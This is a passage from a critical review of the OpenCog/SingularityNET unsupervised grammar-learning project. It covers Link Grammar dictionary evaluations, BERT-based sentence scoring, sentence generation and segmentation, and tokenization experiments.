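Kolonin replied that the reference was there to assess the MST parser, which has no word classes, and that the later grouping step found the classes anyway. That is a fair defence of using the reference to test the parser, but the Grammar Tester also scored finished dictionaries by their links, so a dictionary that confused the two senses of "saw" could get the same F1 as one that kept them apart. *Profiling neural grammar induction on morphemically tokenised child-directed speech* (Marcheva, Biberauer and Sun, 2025) found a similar gap between scores and structure in neural models, where those with the highest F1 did not necessarily attach word parts such as endings in a linguistically plausible way.

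The objection also bears on how many classes a grammar needs. Vepstas expected very poor grammars from five or six classes, passable ones from 200 or 300, and decent ones from 3,000 to 8,000. The team's 500 was above the number he thought passable but far below the number he thought decent. Kolonin told Vepstas that he agreed with much of his reasoning, and that he would consider trying Vepstas's plan to do without MST parses if the neural approach brought no breakthrough.

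### Vepstas tests the dictionaries

In June 2019 Vepstas tested three ULL dictionaries with his own tool. The team had learned all three from the children's books, one using the English dictionary's parses, one using sequential parses, and one using MST parses that used scores from a neural network. Vepstas compared their links with those of the English dictionary on five sets of sentences. Two sets, "gold" and "silver", came from Project Gutenberg books, as did the training text. One was child-directed speech, and the other two, "basic" and "fixes", were example sentences that come with the Link Grammar parser.

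The table gives F1 on all sentences, including those with words missing from the dictionary. The last column shows the scores for one of Vepstas's own dictionaries, which had only about 1,600 words.

| Test sentences | English parses | Sequential parses | Neural MST parses | Vepstas's dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.809 | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.476 |
| Silver | 0.720 | 0.542 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
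| Child-directed speech | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.436 | 0.595 |
| Basic | 0.226 | 0.050 | 0.277 | 0.491 |
| Fixes | 0.246 | 0.202 | 0.256 | 0.479 |

Vepstas announced two breakthroughs, one of which was that the learner preserved whatever grammar it was given. When he skipped sentences with unknown words, the dictionary learned from English parses reached an F1 of 0.969 on gold and 0.882 on silver. He proposed repeating the test with parses from other systems, such as the Stanford parser, and adjusting the learner until its output matched each input grammar. After that, he argued, one could trust whatever it produced from an unknown language.

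The high scores support this only for familiar text. The gold sentences came from the same collection of books as the training text, and about half of them were dropped because they contained unknown words. Only 25 of the 579 "basic" sentences had no unknown words, and F1 on those was 0.096. A learner can also preserve a grammar without finding the right one, because if it faithfully reproduces its input, it will reproduce the parser's mistakes too.

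Vepstas's other claimed breakthrough was that the quality of the parses mattered relatively little. He based this on the small gap between the sequential and neural dictionaries, and noted that the neural one was worse. But it was worse only on gold and silver. It scored four times as high as the sequential one on child-directed speech, and was also ahead on "basic" and "fixes". Kolonin disagreed with Vepstas for another reason. He argued that parses did matter because the dictionary learned from English parses had done far better than the rest.

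Vepstas replied that this dictionary had an unfair advantage, because its input came from the same grammar that served as the reference. He still expected sequential, MST and neural parses to lead to the same dictionary if the training text was large enough, and proposed texts 10 and 100 times larger to test this. Goertzel answered that everyone understood the claim, but that it wasn't clear when a text of feasible size would be large enough.

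The last column of the table is better evidence for the value of more data. Vepstas's small dictionary did worse than the ULL dictionaries on most of the Gutenberg scores but clearly better on everything else. He credited the improvement to three changes: a broader training text, perhaps 10 to 100 times as many observations, and a way of handling unknown words. The parser tries an unknown word in each of the larger classes and keeps the best parse. All three changes came together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

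Vepstas also tested how similar words should be before they are grouped together. With one of his methods, raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.85 increased precision on child-directed speech only from 0.651 to 0.666, while recall fell from 0.580 to 0.441. Narrow classes missed many correct links and avoided few wrong ones, the same weakness that makes ILE overfit. When he broke down recall by link type, he found no sign that his dictionaries did better on important links, such as subjects and objects, than on the rest.

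### The end of calibration

The plan to adjust the learner on known grammars continued in Vepstas's own pipeline, but with artificial languages instead of existing parsers. A program would generate a language with known statistical properties, and the learner would try to recover its grammar from sample text. Researchers could then compare the recovered grammar exactly with the original, without treating the English dictionary as the correct answer.

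*Calibrating Unsupervised Language Learning* (2021) explains why the work stopped late that year. It wasn't clear that the settings for generating artificial languages matched the ways human languages are complex, so a learner tuned on artificial languages might not suit human ones. Nobody could tell at a glance whether a learned grammar of an artificial language was garbage, as any English speaker can with English, so every step would also have needed its own measuring tools. In November 2022 Vepstas still listed calibration as "mothballed", and still maintained that counting enough disjuncts would average out the errors in the parses.

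## Neural guidance and later uses of Link Grammar

By 2019 the team had decided it needed better parses. In the April thread where Vepstas argued that the learner would filter out errors, Goertzel proposed three ways to get better parses. The team could reparse the text with a poor grammar, learn a slightly better grammar from the slightly better parses, and repeat. It could have a neural network guide the parser and learn the grammar from the results in one pass. Or it could combine the two, with the network and the growing grammar both guiding each round of parsing.

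A feedback loop can preserve mistakes. If parses mistakenly link "tuna" to "fish", the grammar learned from them permits that link, and the next round may produce it again. A neural network adds outside information that could stop the mistake from recurring. Vepstas instead wanted to replace the MST parser with something even cruder, so that the team would concentrate on grouping words and weighting disjuncts.

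The team had the MST parser use word-pair scores from BERT, a neural network that Google had trained to fill in missing words. In the slides *Interpretable Natural Language Processing*, Kolonin (2021) calls this "BERT-Milking" and concludes that neither it nor ordinary MST parsing could beat sequential parses.

### Using BERT only to rate sentences

In 2020, Goertzel and colleagues proposed using BERT only to estimate how probable a sentence is, and having a symbolic learner induce the grammar. Because the method does not use the network's internal representations, a newer model can easily replace BERT.

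To rate "she answered quickly", the program multiplies three probabilities:

$$P_f = P(\text{she}) \cdot P(\text{answered} \mid \text{she}) \cdot P(\text{quickly} \mid \text{she answered})$$

For the middle factor, it gives BERT the word "she" followed by two masked positions, and reads off the probability of "answered" in the first of them. It then works backwards from "quickly" to get a second product, $P_b$, and takes the geometric mean of the two:

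$$P(S) = \sqrt{P_f \cdot P_b}$$

In an invented example, if the forward product is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and the backward product is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004, the sentence gets their geometric mean, 0.0002. The two products would be equal if BERT's separate guesses were consistent with each other, since both would give the probability of the same three words. The guesses aren't fully consistent, so the mean is a compromise.

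On this view, a good grammar accepts sentences to which BERT assigns a high probability, tends to reject improbable ones, and is as short as possible. Goertzel and colleagues preferred to build a grammar rule by rule, using BERT's probabilities to guide each step. They thought that generating grammars at random and scoring each one, though possible in principle, would take far too much computation.

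### Word classes and word senses

The program replaces each word of each sentence with a blank, one at a time. It then fills every blank with every word in the vocabulary and records the probability of the resulting sentence. "Small" and "noisy" both fit "the ___ kids play", while "eat" does not. The program groups words with similar scores across all the blanks into the same class.

This could reduce the overfitting of the Grammar Learner's strictest method, because BERT can rate "noisy dogs play" even if the training text never contains it. But this approach needs a good neural model of the language, which a language with little text is unlikely to have.

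The same scores can separate the senses of a word. In "the test was a success", the program replaces "test" with each other word in turn, and the resulting scores form a profile of that occurrence. Occurrences with similar profiles count as one sense, and each sense can then join a different class.

Goertzel and colleagues tried this on 16 sentences with 146 words, eight of them clearly ambiguous. When they told the program to find two senses per word, it separated them with an F1 of 0.91. They called the result for "fat" perfect, though the program had split the two adjectives, grouping "Santiago became fat" with two uses of "fat" as a noun and putting "the fat cat" in the other group. For "time", it grouped the noun in "time will fly away" with the verb in "you will time the duration".

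Word classes were harder. The program found 15, and some were convincing, such as "the, my, his", "they, he, I, you" and "morning, night", but others, such as "dress, and", were not. It left 67 of the 108 entries unclassified (a word with two senses has two entries). Goertzel and colleagues expected more text to help and thought a later pass might classify some of the remaining words.

### Testing a rule by reversing it

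The program tests a proposed rule by reversing the direction of its connectors:

```
kids: small- & the-;    % permits "the small kids"
kids: small+ & the+;    % permits "kids small the"
```

The program makes matching changes to the other words' entries and generates sentences from both versions, such as "the small kids play football" and "kids small the play football". If the reversal makes the sentences much less probable, the program keeps the original rule.

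For the trial, the researchers wrote a grammar of six words with 15 correct rules, and added six false ones. The enlarged grammar could produce "kids eat the the small candy kids eat candy the small quickly quickly". The test rejected all six false rules, but also three of the correct ones. One of the three was

```
eat: kids-;
```

which permits "the kids eat". That sentence is grammatical, but BERT may find it improbable because it lacks an object. The reversed rule permits "eat the kids", which is grammatical too, as a command. The probability therefore need not fall, and the program discards a correct rule. This would probably happen more often in a language with freer word order, such as Russian.

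People had written all 21 rules, so the trial tested a filter but not whether a program could learn them. Mistakes in learned rules may also be harder to catch. BERT rates strings of words and not the links between them, so a dictionary that wrongly links "tuna" to "fish" can still generate "tuna isa fish" and get full credit.

Goertzel and colleagues planned to apply the method to a large corpus next, but no larger trial seems to have followed. In his 2021 slides, Kolonin named a different next step, curriculum learning, which starts with easy sentences and moves on to harder ones. In *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning* (2022), Kolonin and Ramesh still described the unsupervised parses as low-quality and as the critical part of the pipeline.

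### Putting a dictionary to use

Kolonin had meanwhile begun to study what a program can do with a Link Grammar dictionary. He worked with Vignav Ramesh, then a high-school student and an intern at SingularityNET.

Their first application was dividing unpunctuated text into sentences, which is useful for speech recognition output. One test input in Ramesh's slides, *Interpretable Natural Language Segmentation and Generation Using Link Grammar*, is "tuna is a fish eagle is a bird dog is a mammal". The program found 85 of 87 sentence boundaries in the project's simple English text, and seven of nine in ten sentences from a Gutenberg book. On the Gutenberg sentences, two existing tools found none because they rely on punctuation, and a neural tool found one or two. Ramesh's commands for these tests load the hand-written English dictionary.

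The second application was sentence generation. *Natural Language Generation Using Link Grammar for General Conversational Intelligence* (Ramesh and Kolonin, 2021) describes a program that takes a list of words and searches for every order that forms a grammatical sentence. The program discards orders that fail simple checks, such as whether the first word can link to the right. It then checks that neighbouring words can link, with special treatment for phrases like "is a human", where "is" links to "human" and skips "a". From "mom", "dad", "company", "wants", "join", "the" and "to", it produces "mom wants dad to join the company" and "dad wants mom to join the company".

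They tested both a learned and a hand-written dictionary for this application. The table shows how often the program returned only the original sentence, several sentences including the original, or more than 25 sentences.

| Dictionary | Test sentences | Only the original | Several, with the original | More than 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 42 words | 92, simple English | 62 | 30 | 0 |
| Hand-written | The same 92 | 8 | 57 | 27 |
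| Hand-written | 54, *Anne's House of Dreams* | 1 | 53 | 0 |

Ramesh and Kolonin report an accuracy of 100% for the learned dictionary and 71% for the hand-written one on the simple sentences. The learned dictionary did better because it has only five word classes and only the word uses found in its small source text, so it permits few wrong word orders. It was also built from high-quality Link Grammar parses, so its score is not evidence of learning from raw text.

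The accuracy figure is also generous, because an attempt counts as a success whenever the original sentence is among the results, provided there are no more than 25. A four-word sentence has only 24 possible orders, so a program without grammar could return all of them and be right every time. Ramesh and Kolonin's program also beat a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, which they had set up for the same task. On the novel, their program scored 0.65 on a measure of matching word pairs, while the transformer scored 0.33.

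They later extended the generator to question answering, where it builds a grammatical answer around a few seed words. They tested it on the simple English text and on Stanford's collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. A 42-word dictionary could not have covered those articles, so that test must have used a larger one, most likely the hand-written dictionary. The applications show that a good Link Grammar dictionary is useful, but only the generator used a learned one, and only on a toy text.

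### Learning where words begin and end

The ULL pipeline had always received its text already divided into words. Kolonin and Ramesh wanted a program to learn this step too. They first tried mutual information, the measure the MST parser used, but it broke English words into pieces. Transition freedom worked better. It counts how many different characters can follow or precede a given string. In English, "q" has few possible successors, while almost any letter can follow a space. The program cuts the text where the freedom rises far enough above its average.

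The table shows the F1 scores, with those of a method that looks words up in a ready-made list.

| Language | Transition freedom | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The English and Russian scores are less impressive than they look because both languages put spaces between words, and the reference was made by splitting the text at spaces and punctuation. The best settings used single characters, so the program mainly had to find which characters are separators. It also split numbers at the decimal point. When Kolonin and Ramesh removed the spaces, F1 fell to 0.42 for English and 0.26 for Russian, while segmenting with the word list still gave 0.79 and 0.72. Chinese is the better test of the main task because it is written without spaces.

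They had also chosen the settings by comparing the results with the reference, which isn't available for an unknown language. Kolonin (2023), in *Self-tuning hyper-parameters for unsupervised cross-lingual tokenization*, looked for measures that could replace it. One was how much the division into words compresses the text. Another was agreement between two models trained on different halves of the text. A third was

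$$\tilde{S} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 L}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the divided text and $L$ is the number of different words in it. $\tilde{S}$ is 0 if all words are equally common, and rises as a few words come to dominate, as they do in real languages.

Agreement between the two halves correlated with F1 at 0.95 in English and 0.79 in Russian, but at −0.09 in Chinese. $\tilde{S}$ correlated with F1 more consistently, at 0.94 in English, 0.87 in Russian and 0.79 in Chinese. Kolonin cautions that the training texts differed greatly in size and subject. He presented the work as a step towards the full programme of Vepstas and Goertzel, but neither tokenization paper reported learning a grammar.

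### The case for a readable grammar

Ramesh and Kolonin distinguish explainable AI, whose results people can understand, from interpretable AI, whose model they can understand as well. Kolonin argues that the difference matters when the training data contain errors or gaps, because an explanation helps people locate the resulting fault, but an interpretable model also lets them repair it. Ideally, they could trace the fault back to the text that caused it.

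For example, someone who looks up the rule for "the kids eat" in the dictionary can see whether "eat" may appear without an object, which other verbs share its class, and which entry to change. Goertzel and colleagues note that researchers had recovered parses from BERT only by using labelled examples and complicated transformations of the network's internal state.

Even the hand-written English dictionary is hard to read and correct, because it covers nearly 87,000 word forms and a change to one class affects every word in that class. A learned dictionary is harder to read because its classes have no names like "noun". Readable rules help people correct errors only if there are few enough errors to fix by hand.

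A Link Grammar dictionary also leaves out most of what words mean. Ramesh and Kolonin's generator produces both "the cat caught a mouse" and "the mouse caught a cat" from the same five words. Both are grammatical, and the dictionary has no information for ranking the first above the second. A neural model can give the first a higher probability, because the probability of a sentence reflects sense as well as grammar. Ramesh and Kolonin left the choice between such sentences to future work.

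Text alone also doesn't connect words to the things they stand for, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. OpenCog's *Learning*, the introduction to Vepstas's code, raises this problem. Goertzel and colleagues accepted that human-level language would need grounding in something other than text, but their method did not attempt it.

### The code and Kolonin's research today

SingularityNET's instructions for the ULL code still specify Python 3.6 and Ubuntu 16.04, both released in 2016, but Vepstas's separate version is still being developed. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded a change to its "learn" repository in June 2025. OpenCog lists this version under active research, describes it as "mature", and is reworking it in a newer repository, "Agents", for use in an interactive environment. OpenCog also still maintains the hand-written Link Grammar, and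 announced version 5.13.0 of the parser in October 2025.

Kolonin continued working on the subject for some years. His project Aigents published a programme for a June 2023 workshop that lists a talk by him on self-tuning tokenization and on dividing words into their parts. His recent work is about learning from experience. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes a program that plays the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The program reduces each frame to a few readable values, such as the horizontal positions of the ball and the paddle. It then records which situation followed which, how often, and whether it scored points or lost a life next.

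In one experiment, the program built its record by watching a scripted player that averaged 553 points over 100 games. The program averaged 544 points when it played from that record alone, and 839 when it could also learn from its own successes. The approach is related to the language work, since Kolonin and Ramesh had suggested in 2022 that their method for finding word boundaries might also divide a stream of events into meaningful episodes.
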